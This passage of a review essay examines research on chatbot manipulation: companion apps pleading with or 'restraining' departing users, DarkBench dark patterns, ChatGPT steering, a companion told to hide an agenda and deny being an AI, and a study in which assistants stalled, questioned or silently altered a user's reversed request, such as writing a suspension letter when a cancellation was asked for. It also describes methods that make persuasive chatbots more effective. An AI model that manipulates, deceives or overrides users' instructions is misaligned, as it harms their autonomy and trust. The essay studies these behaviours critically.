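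For the comparison with medicine to hold, a user needs to know before answering who will receive the information, including whoever set up the chatbot and anyone they share it with. The user also needs to know whether the answer will improve the help on offer or serve some other purpose. The benefit chatbot fails on the second point because it asked after it had already given its help. A general awareness that chats may not be private isn't enough. In the same survey, 82% of people called their chatbot conversations sensitive, and on average they doubted that the conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Some of them may have accepted the risk to their privacy, but they could hardly have taken into account a purpose hidden from them.

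A useful test is whether the person would still have answered if the chatbot had first said who wanted the information and why. The participant planning a honeymoon might willingly tell a travel adviser the wedding date, or tell a friendly chatbot how the couple met, but would probably not tell either to a stranger who admitted to compiling a profile. Even a fully informed user can consent only for themselves, though, and the participant's mother had no say in whether a chatbot learned her opinion of the marriage.

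## Companion apps that plead with users not to leave

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have a commercial reason to prolong conversations, because most earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots reply when someone says goodbye, and whether the reply keeps people talking. The project grew out of earlier work in which De Freitas's team found that AI companions made people less lonely.

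### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Unlike people who close a web page, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond. To find out how often this happens, the researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The figure was 11.8% for 2,198 conversations from their loneliness research, in which people talked with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day.

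Most conversations ended without a goodbye. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more involved users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That is plausible, but a search of the whole conversation is also more likely to find a word like "goodbye" when the conversation is long.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

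The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, or 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

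| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
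| Fear of missing out: staying will bring a reward | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint: the user may not leave | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish and is based on the other five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The figure was 43% in the first draft, and the phrase "nearly half" is still in the closing discussion of the latest version.

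The researchers chose Flourish as a contrast and expected it to let people leave. It focuses on mental health, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive. Its result shows that a companion app doesn't have to plead. But one app isn't enough to show that its purpose made the difference, and the rates for the other five don't closely match how they make money. Chai carried advertisements and sold premium features, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

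### Abrupt goodbyes and possessive characters

A language model and a script produced these 1,200 farewells, though the abstract calls them "real farewells". GPT-4o was told to ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation going, and after four exchanges the script said goodbye regardless of the topic. "You're leaving already?" is a natural response to someone who asks about your life and then leaves a minute later. The script may therefore have inflated the counts for premature exit and pressure to respond, which together make up half of all the tactics the researchers found. The abrupt goodbye is a weaker explanation when a chatbot claims to exist solely for the user or describes grabbing the user's arm.

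The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, but they had devised the categories together and knew what results were expected. Their agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that an outsider would call every one of these replies manipulative.

The audit also doesn't show that any company designed the pleading. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai's description mentions millions of "user-created Characters". A character that a user wrote as a jealous boyfriend may plead because that fits his description. A language model that has learned from romantic fiction could also produce such lines without instructions. Or a company might train its model to lengthen conversations, and the model might learn to plead because pleading keeps users talking. The company would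 then be responsible for the goal, even if nobody had written the manipulative lines.

De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open and say that designers may not know how common these replies are. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) likewise suggests that designers may treat human-like cues as normal practice and not recognise an ethical problem. Internal documents could establish the cause for a particular app. Outsiders could get some evidence by running the same character on a different model, or the same model without the character.

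In *Playing Games with My Heart*, a newer audit of companion apps, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) count a feature as a dark pattern if it benefits the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent". This is a sensible way to judge the effect on users, who feel the same pull whoever wrote the plea. It is less useful for deciding how much to blame a company, although leaving the pleading in place after learning about it is also a choice.

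### What "14 times" means

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with US adults to test whether the tactics work. The abstract describes 3,300 nationally representative participants, but the final samples total 3,458, and the paper describes only the second and third samples as nationally representative.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The website then told them to choose one of three farewells and send it. Jessie answered with a randomly chosen reply, either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. After that, people could press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but didn't tell them so beforehand. The table shows what the average person did after Jessie's reply.

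| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did, by more than chance would explain. The paper's claim that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the number of messages in the last row. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply sent almost 16 times as many messages as those who got a friendly goodbye, so the increase was more than 14 times the friendly-goodbye number. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeated the 14× claim.

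This ratio, like King's College London's figure of 12.5 times for personal data, is so high partly because the comparison group did almost nothing. In absolute terms, the reply led people to send 3.4 more messages, of about five words each, and to stay 82 seconds longer. These effects are still large, at 1.3 standard deviations for messages and 1.0 for time. The other four replies added between 26 and 47 seconds.

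Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic in the experiment, but the audit found it in only about 6% of the five apps' replies. As a rough estimate, if each tactic had the same effect in the apps as in the experiment, the average goodbye would last about 15 seconds longer than if every companion had said a friendly goodbye. That is a small difference for any one user, but it could be worth something to a company with millions of users.

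The real effect could be smaller, because Jessie's users said goodbye only when the website told them to and may have had nowhere else to be. It could also be larger, because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and had a paid task to finish.

The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from emotional manipulation. A friendly goodbye closes a conversation, but after "I want to say one more thing" the user has to reply to hear the rest. A better comparison would include a reply that invited an answer without any emotional appeal, such as "Shall we carry on with this tomorrow?"

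### Curiosity, anger and politeness

To find out what people did with the extra time, the researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had sent at least one more message, fifty for each tactic. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Since most tactics drew only one or two more messages on average, much of the extra engagement was probably people saying goodbye again.

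More than half of those who replied to the premature-exit and emotional-neglect messages did so politely. When Jessie kept pleading with one participant and said it feared being left alone again, the participant reassured it by saying, "You have been more than enough." Another participant suggested talking again after eight that evening, after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm.

These people presumably knew that Jessie was software. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. She therefore doubts that laws requiring regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human will help much.

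Everyone in the sample who got the fear-of-missing-out reply showed curiosity, often with an answer like "Sure what is it?" The restraint message provoked the most hostility. About a third of the people who answered it reacted negatively, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when Jessie replied. The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether a reply made a feeling stronger and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. For every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which is consistent with people retorting quickly and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers see the result for enjoyment as evidence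 that the tactics keep people chatting without giving them anything they value.

The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because only the replies were randomly assigned, not people's feelings about them. People also rated their feelings after the extra conversation, which could have influenced the ratings. For example, someone who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" might conclude that they must have been curious.

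The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether conversation length matters. Participants talked with Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes and then got a friendly goodbye or the fear-of-missing-out reply. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after either length. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

However, curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and less than a third of a message. The total effect was nearly as large in standard deviations as in the first experiment, where it was 82 seconds and 3.4 messages, so measured curiosity seems to explain less than a tenth of it. Much of the rest may be conversational habit, since people usually wait when someone says they have one more thing to say.

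### Which tactics put people off

A company that keeps users in a chat for another minute may lose them permanently. The researchers studied this risk after a participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional companion app said goodbye and the companion replied. They then rated the reply and said what they would do if they used the app.

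People saw all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but only three detectably increased their intention to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, that intention averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. It averaged 48 after premature exit and 43 after fear of missing out. Restraint and neglect also made people more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued, though the averages stayed below 40.

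The tactic that kept people longest thus carried no detectable penalty. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses the fear of missing out. His experiment supports only the weaker claim that the manipulation didn't make people want to quit, since readers did rate that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people when they sensed an intent to manipulate them. If so, learning to recognise the tactic may offer some protection.

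The experiment may have missed a small penalty. The neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt for a companion and may have put some participants off too. Participants also judged a single message from an app they had never used, and what they said they would do may not predict whether they would delete it.

### Pleading in longer relationships

Fifteen minutes with Jessie can't show what happens when someone tries to leave a companion after months of talking to it every day. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer felt she needed the support. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". The relationship ended, but when she logged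 in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

In a more frightening case, a Character.AI companion criticised a woman's clothes, called her an idiot, and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her and made her afraid to try another such relationship. Another user had based the character on someone in a novel who had a mental illness, so the company may never have planned the threat, but its product still sent it to someone who didn't know the book.

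*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes a user who worried about getting into trouble for missing a nine o'clock curfew. The user's romantic companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." Staying could have got the user into trouble outside the app, a kind of harm that none of the experiments with Jessie could measure.

Companions don't always discourage people from leaving. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have her companion. Several people in Chen and Hiniker's study valued the company and the feeling that something was on their side. The researchers recruited through social media and contacted people who had posted about their relationships, so the study shows that these things happen but not how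 often.

The audit by Rauh and colleagues covers Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu as they were in November 2025. One researcher followed the same script in each app and told the companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most companions expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's companion answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats.

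These were single messages, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the earlier audit. They do suggest that some apps were still pleading with users after De Freitas and colleagues' study, including when users cancelled a subscription, which puts more money at stake than an ordinary goodbye. All five apps also encouraged users to come back regularly, for example with daily rewards or messages of concern after an absence. The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as a dark pattern, as when a character thanked the user for a purchase.

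### Do general assistants do the same?

De Freitas and colleagues left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, because people don't usually go to them for a relationship. The best-known test of dark patterns in the models behind such assistants is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 660 prompts, each designed to bring out one of six behaviours:

- Brand bias is favouring the developer's own products.
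- User retention is fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is.
- Sycophancy is reinforcing a user's beliefs at the expense of honesty.
- Anthropomorphization is claiming to be a person or to have human feelings.
- Harmful generation is producing dangerous or misleading material on request.
- Sneaking is changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

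The researchers defined each behaviour, wrote sample prompts by hand, had language models produce more like them, and reviewed the results. They then gave every prompt once to each of 14 models. Three other language model instances judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

On average, the graders found the behaviour they were checking for in 48% of answers, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. User retention appeared in 77% of answers, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

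That 77% measures feigned friendship, not replies to a goodbye, so it doesn't show that ordinary assistants try harder than companion apps to keep users from leaving. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a category closer to the behaviour of companion apps, covering outputs that steer people toward prolonged or repeated interaction. DarkBench also uses prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, so its rates provide little evidence about everyday conversations. The overall average is even harder to interpret because it includes harmful generation, in which a model does what the user asked.

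All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the system prompts that companies add in their products. The scores therefore measure how those models answered provocative prompts and are a poor guide to what current assistants do.

Using models as graders made it possible to judge 9,240 answers three times each. But the graders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were also among the 14 models under test, and a grader may be too lenient on answers that resemble its own. Kran and colleagues checked for this leniency by comparing how each grader scored its own developer's models with how the other two scored them. The graders mostly agreed about how the developers compared, but Gemini found less brand bias in Gemini models than the others did.

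Such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that all three graders share. If training has biased them toward warm, chatty replies, they may all miss the same false friendliness, much as a single AI interviewer can push thousands of answers in one direction. They could also all be too strict and penalize harmless warmth. Human experts reviewed samples of the grading, which is the right kind of check, but it would be more convincing if they judged the answers without seeing the graders' verdicts or the models' names, and if the researchers reported how often they agreed for each category.

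Later chat logs show that general-purpose assistants can also plead when users treat them as partners. Five of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. When one of them told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it said this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He asked what it was worried about. The role a user gives a chatbot may therefore matter as much as whether its maker sells it as a companion. Hiniker and colleagues report that in more ordinary conversations, ChatGPT and Claude often prolong the exchange by offering more help, such as more ways to cook potatoes.

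## Assistants that suggest what to talk about next

An assistant steers a conversation when it tries to set the next direction with a suggestion or a follow-up question, such as an offer of more ways to cook potatoes. Chatbots have done this since they were first built. Companion apps do it when a user says goodbye, but an assistant can do it after every reply.

### ELIZA's questions

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at MIT that could hold a typed conversation without understanding any of it. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and applied the rule attached to the one it found. In Weizenbaum's example, a rule turns any sentence beginning "I am" into a question, so "I am very unhappy these days" becomes "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had said earlier.

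In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, twelve of ELIZA's fifteen replies ask the user for something. Each answer supplies words for the next question, so the program can keep the conversation going.

ELIZA also influenced which subject came next. If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one its script's author had ranked highest, and it ignored everything outside a single phrase. When the user in the sample conversation hopes to get along better with their mother, ELIZA asks to hear more about the family, though the user might have had more to say about getting along with people.

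Weizenbaum's script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum points out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as does much of the feeling of being understood. The assumption also makes steering harder to notice, because even an arbitrary choice of subject can look like insight.

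### Was Carl Rogers neutral?

ELIZA's script imitated the style of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist who thought that therapists should offer warmth and empathy and let the client lead. His therapy was known as non-directive. But in the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters found that they could change what people talked about, and how, with small signs of interest such as "hm-hm". According to *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* (Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh, 2018), other psychologists soon used these experiments to argue that Rogers's method was directive too.

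In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax tested whether Rogers responded neutrally to what a client said, using recorded excerpts from one long, successful therapy. Raters scored nine features of the client's statements, such as insight, vagueness and anxiety, and how warm, empathic and directive Rogers was in reply. Rogers's manner varied with five of the nine features. For example, he was warmer or more empathic when the client showed insight. Most of the features he favoured became more common over the course of the therapy, while most of the others did not.

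This suggests that an accepting reply can steer a client without proposing anything, much as confirming feedback steers a witness. But Truax studied only one client, who might have gained insight anyway, and Rogers may have become warmer because the client was opening up. Eelen and colleagues similarly note that the early experiments ignored the client's influence on the therapist.

A later and much larger study, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to score the transcripts of 1,573 therapy sessions with 37 clients. Clients disclosed slightly more just after an empathic reply or an exploratory question. The link was weak for both (a coefficient of 0.086, where 0 would mean no link), and the study did not assign replies at random, so therapists may have asked more questions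 when clients were already talking freely. The quality of the therapist-client relationship in the previous session made no detectable difference.

### How often people follow ChatGPT's suggestions

*Bowling with ChatGPT* measures steering in everyday use. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. Unlike participants in most experiments, these people wrote most of their messages without knowing that researchers would read them.

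The researchers counted an attempt to steer whenever ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information. They used GPT-4o to judge from the user's next message whether the user had gone along with it. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and ignored one in 24.6%, and ChatGPT made none in the remaining 57.1%. Users followed about 43% of the attempts to steer.

This definition of following doesn't distinguish between answering a question that helps with the original request and accepting an offer to do something new. Someone who asks for a train time counts as following if they answer when ChatGPT asks which city they are leaving from, and also if they say yes when it offers to plan the whole holiday.

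The most striking result concerns change over time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 11% of conversations contained at least one suggestion that the user followed. Afterwards, the figure rose to almost 50%. (The paper gives these as shares of conversations, but does so while discussing shares of turns, so there is some doubt about exactly what they measure.)

The share of conversations that include a followed suggestion depends on their length, because longer conversations have more chances to include one. Conversations in the data averaged six turns. If each turn independently had an 18.3% chance of containing a followed suggestion, a six-turn conversation would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.817^6).

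Over the whole period, the actual share was only 30.1%. One reason is that a few very long conversations raise the average length, and most are probably much shorter than six turns. Followed suggestions also seem to cluster, so some conversations contain many and others none.

Longer conversations could explain part of the rise the researchers report, but not all of it, because the share of turns with a followed suggestion also rose. Conversations that involved steering got longer after GPT-4o arrived, and a longer conversation has more turns in which a user might follow a suggestion. At a constant rate of 5.7% per turn, about 11% of two-turn conversations would contain a followed suggestion, compared with about half of twelve-turn conversations. The effects of length and of users' willingness to follow suggestions are hard to separate, since accepting a suggestion adds at least one turn.

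GPT-4o's labels are another source of uncertainty. When the researchers checked them against human judgements on 262 turns, the steering labels were right 75% of the time, so the true share of followed suggestions could be quite different from 18.3%. The rise over time is more reliable, provided that GPT-4o made the same kinds of mistake throughout. The participants were also heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity each, and people who use ChatGPT occasionally may respond differently.

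Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 34.4% where they used it as an assistant and 25.3% where they used it as an adviser. Conversations in which users followed suggestions also contained more personal information. This link comes partly from the definition, because answering a personal question from ChatGPT counts as both following a suggestion and disclosing something.

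These figures don't show whether anyone lost autonomy. A person who asks for a recipe and accepts the offer of a shopping list may have got exactly what they wanted, and the many ignored suggestions show that people often decline. But a low rate wouldn't prove that users were free of influence, since one suggestion made for a covert political purpose could matter more than many offers of shopping lists. To judge a suggestion, we need to know what the user wanted and whether they noticed where the conversation was going.

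### Who felt in control

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 people chat with a companion chatbot called Day over several weeks, most of them at least eight times, and then interviewed them. One language model used each person's history to set goals for the next conversation, and another wrote Day's messages. Day's instructions were sometimes to pursue subjects in depth even when the user tried to deflect, and sometimes to act bored and change the subject. Most participants met both versions. None of the participants knew about the instructions until the interview, when the researchers showed them Day's goals and its notes on their personalities.

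Before the reveal, half of the participants had at times felt that Day had its own agenda. One woman felt "dragged" along at Day's pace, with no time to pause. Day kept bringing up law school after she had tried to move on. It also kept calling her partner her "boyfriend" after she asked it not to, and told her that "partner" felt too formal.

One man said he had never felt out of control. He knew something about how language models work and noticed when Day drew on what he had told it earlier. But he hadn't known about Day's goals, so we can't judge from his feeling of control how much they influenced him. Another participant kept control by answering Day's questions with questions of his own. A third deliberately gave up control, telling Day, "I'll let you be you."

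Some people welcomed being steered. One woman said that ChatGPT agreed with her when she complained, which made her spiral, whereas Day said it was more curious about something else and changed her train of thought. Day's instructions to switch subjects didn't depend on her mood, so the timing may have been lucky. Still, she thought the interruption helped, and a chatbot that always followed her lead would have left her complaining.

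Twelve of the 22 people also acted on Day's suggestions outside the chat. One man went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had suggested it, and others stopped to meditate for a few minutes and then reported back.

People also disagreed about the reveal. The woman who had felt dragged along now thought of Day as the "mastermind" of their conversations, and said that seeing its plan earlier would have helped her organise her replies. The man who had always felt in control liked the design but would rather not have known about it, because he would have kept looking for "hooks". Another participant compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Twelve participants wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. Such a setting would suit this group better than a full explanation or none, because the same behaviour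 annoyed one person and helped another.

Yun and colleagues can't say how common these reactions are. Their participants were mostly students and young professionals recruited through personal networks, and some said being in a study had changed how they talked. Day also had instructions to present itself as human. Participants knew from the consent form that it was an AI, but when one of them asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. Several participants objected to this pretence, which may have made them more suspicious of Day's other behaviour.

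### Changing direction

A user who accepts a suggestion today may want to do the opposite next week. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether an assistant would let them. In one test, six language models each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive usually defended the decision, but then asked the model to write an email offering Alex the job back. In other runs, the executive came to regret the removal, but then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return.

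The models produced a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45, because it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. The earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance, because the five models that Yang also tested without that conversation wrote every message he asked for. Of the 197 usable messages, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, usually an apology or softer wording.

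It is sometimes reasonable for an assistant to ask about a sudden reversal. The executive gave no reason for the change, and a good human assistant might also have asked for one. Users sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, so he told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Unlike the programmer, the executive had never asked the models to enforce the earlier decision.

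Yang then ran an experiment with 360 American adults and a scripted assistant to test how people respond to such resistance. Participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up, and they worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Later in the story, a leading investor pulled out. All the participants then chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant responded in one of six randomly assigned ways.

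| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation letter | Finally preferred suspending to cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reason | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing a reason | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its opinion | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly objected, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 59.6% |
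| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 75% sent the suspension letter. They could read the whole letter, but nothing marked the change. They gave this assistant no higher a rating for questioning their decision than the one that had simply obeyed. People did notice the open objections, and every letter they sent after an open objection matched what they had asked for.

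The 75% figure overstates how many people sent a letter they didn't want. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they preferred to suspend, and 11 still preferred to cancel. The letter may have changed some of those 34 people's minds, or they may have agreed with it already. Even when the assistant followed instructions, 43.3% of people ended up preferring suspension. Many therefore had no firm wish to cancel, which is unsurprising because the money was imaginary.

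The lower sending rates in the middle four rows don't necessarily show persuasion either. Those assistants didn't provide a letter at first, so people had to ask again, and some may not have bothered. This could explain why even a polite offer of an opinion reduced sending. Participants also couldn't edit the letter, which most real assistants allow. The experiment does show that people can approve a reversed decision without seeming to notice any resistance, so an assistant that disagrees should say so outside the document it is writing.

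### Asking before answering

Steering can also help users get what they came for. People with a health question often don't know which details matter, whereas doctors learn to ask for them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models assessed written medical cases accurately, but did less than half as well when ordinary people had to describe the same cases to them. In response, Sayres, Hao and their colleagues at Google developed Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini that asks users for context.

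The research began with interviews in which people used early versions of the chatbot to explore their own health questions. In the first study, one version answered immediately and then asked questions, while another asked questions for several turns before answering. Eight of the ten participants preferred the second version. One said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that he felt more confident because it asked for more information first.

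In the second study, the new version gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten participants answered any of the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". After trying different layouts with twelve more people, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a separate column beside it.

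In the final study, 130 American adults each asked both Wayfinding AI and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash about a health question of their own. They used each for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. In direct comparisons, they preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation to them and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use for a future question, although they were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI's efficiency when they rated each separately.

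Most participants also shared their conversations, which differed considerably between the two.

| | Wayfinding AI | Standard Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| Average turns, all conversations | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| Average turns, questions about the cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Average turns, other health questions | 3.43 | 4.44 |

With Wayfinding AI, people spent more of their turns answering its questions, for example by adding that a rash itched painfully. With standard Gemini, they more often asked it to expand on part of its answer, moved to another topic or stopped earlier. Only conversations about symptoms were clearly longer with Wayfinding AI. Conversations about other questions were shorter on average, though that difference could be due to chance. This is roughly what we would expect if the extra turns were useful,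 since finding the cause of a symptom usually takes more background than explaining what a vaccine does.

The definition in *Bowling with ChatGPT* would count every answer to one of these questions as a followed suggestion, the same as agreeing to a topic that the user had never meant to discuss. But users can often judge whether a question is relevant to their problem. In the two-column layout, they could also ignore the questions and still read an answer.

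Sayres and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the new design, because standard Gemini used an ordinary single-column layout. They also measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the answers were correct or anyone's health improved. A patient may feel well understood by an assistant that asks sensible questions but gives the wrong explanation.

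## Open attempts to persuade in a single conversation

A chatbot can also openly try to persuade the user of a position, though the user may not know who chose that position. Researchers have mostly tested this on political opinions in single conversations, although a field experiment has compared open and covert persuasion over eight weeks.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

One of the largest studies of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Several of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

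Participants first rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged two to ten pairs of messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again, and the researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if the control group averaged 50 at the end and the other group averaged 60, the effect was 10 points. The same effect could result from everyone in the persuasion group moving 10 points or from a fifth of them moving 50.

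Conversations of about nine minutes moved people by an average of 9.4 points. Much of this effect didn't depend on conversation, since reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and talking with the same model added another 2.9. A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how they built and instructed the models. The table shows the average gain from each change. The percentages are relative gains, so a rise from 8.3 to 10.6 points counts as 27%.

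| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (companies' own models) | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
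| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The study tested two kinds of post-training, which is further training for a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The more successful method was choosing between replies. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This raised one small model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, which seems to be the source of the study's headline figure of 51% for post-training. The other method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made no detectable difference.

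A developer's ordinary post-training may matter just as much. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained the newer version, so it may have made the model more persuasive without meaning to.

Personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, which counts against the fear that they persuade mainly by exploiting a profile of the user. The researchers tried three ways of using people's initial opinions, two of which also used details such as age and party, and none increased persuasion by more than a point. But even a chatbot without a profile could read the user's messages and answer their objections, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from responding to what someone has just written.

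### Why persuasive models made more false claims

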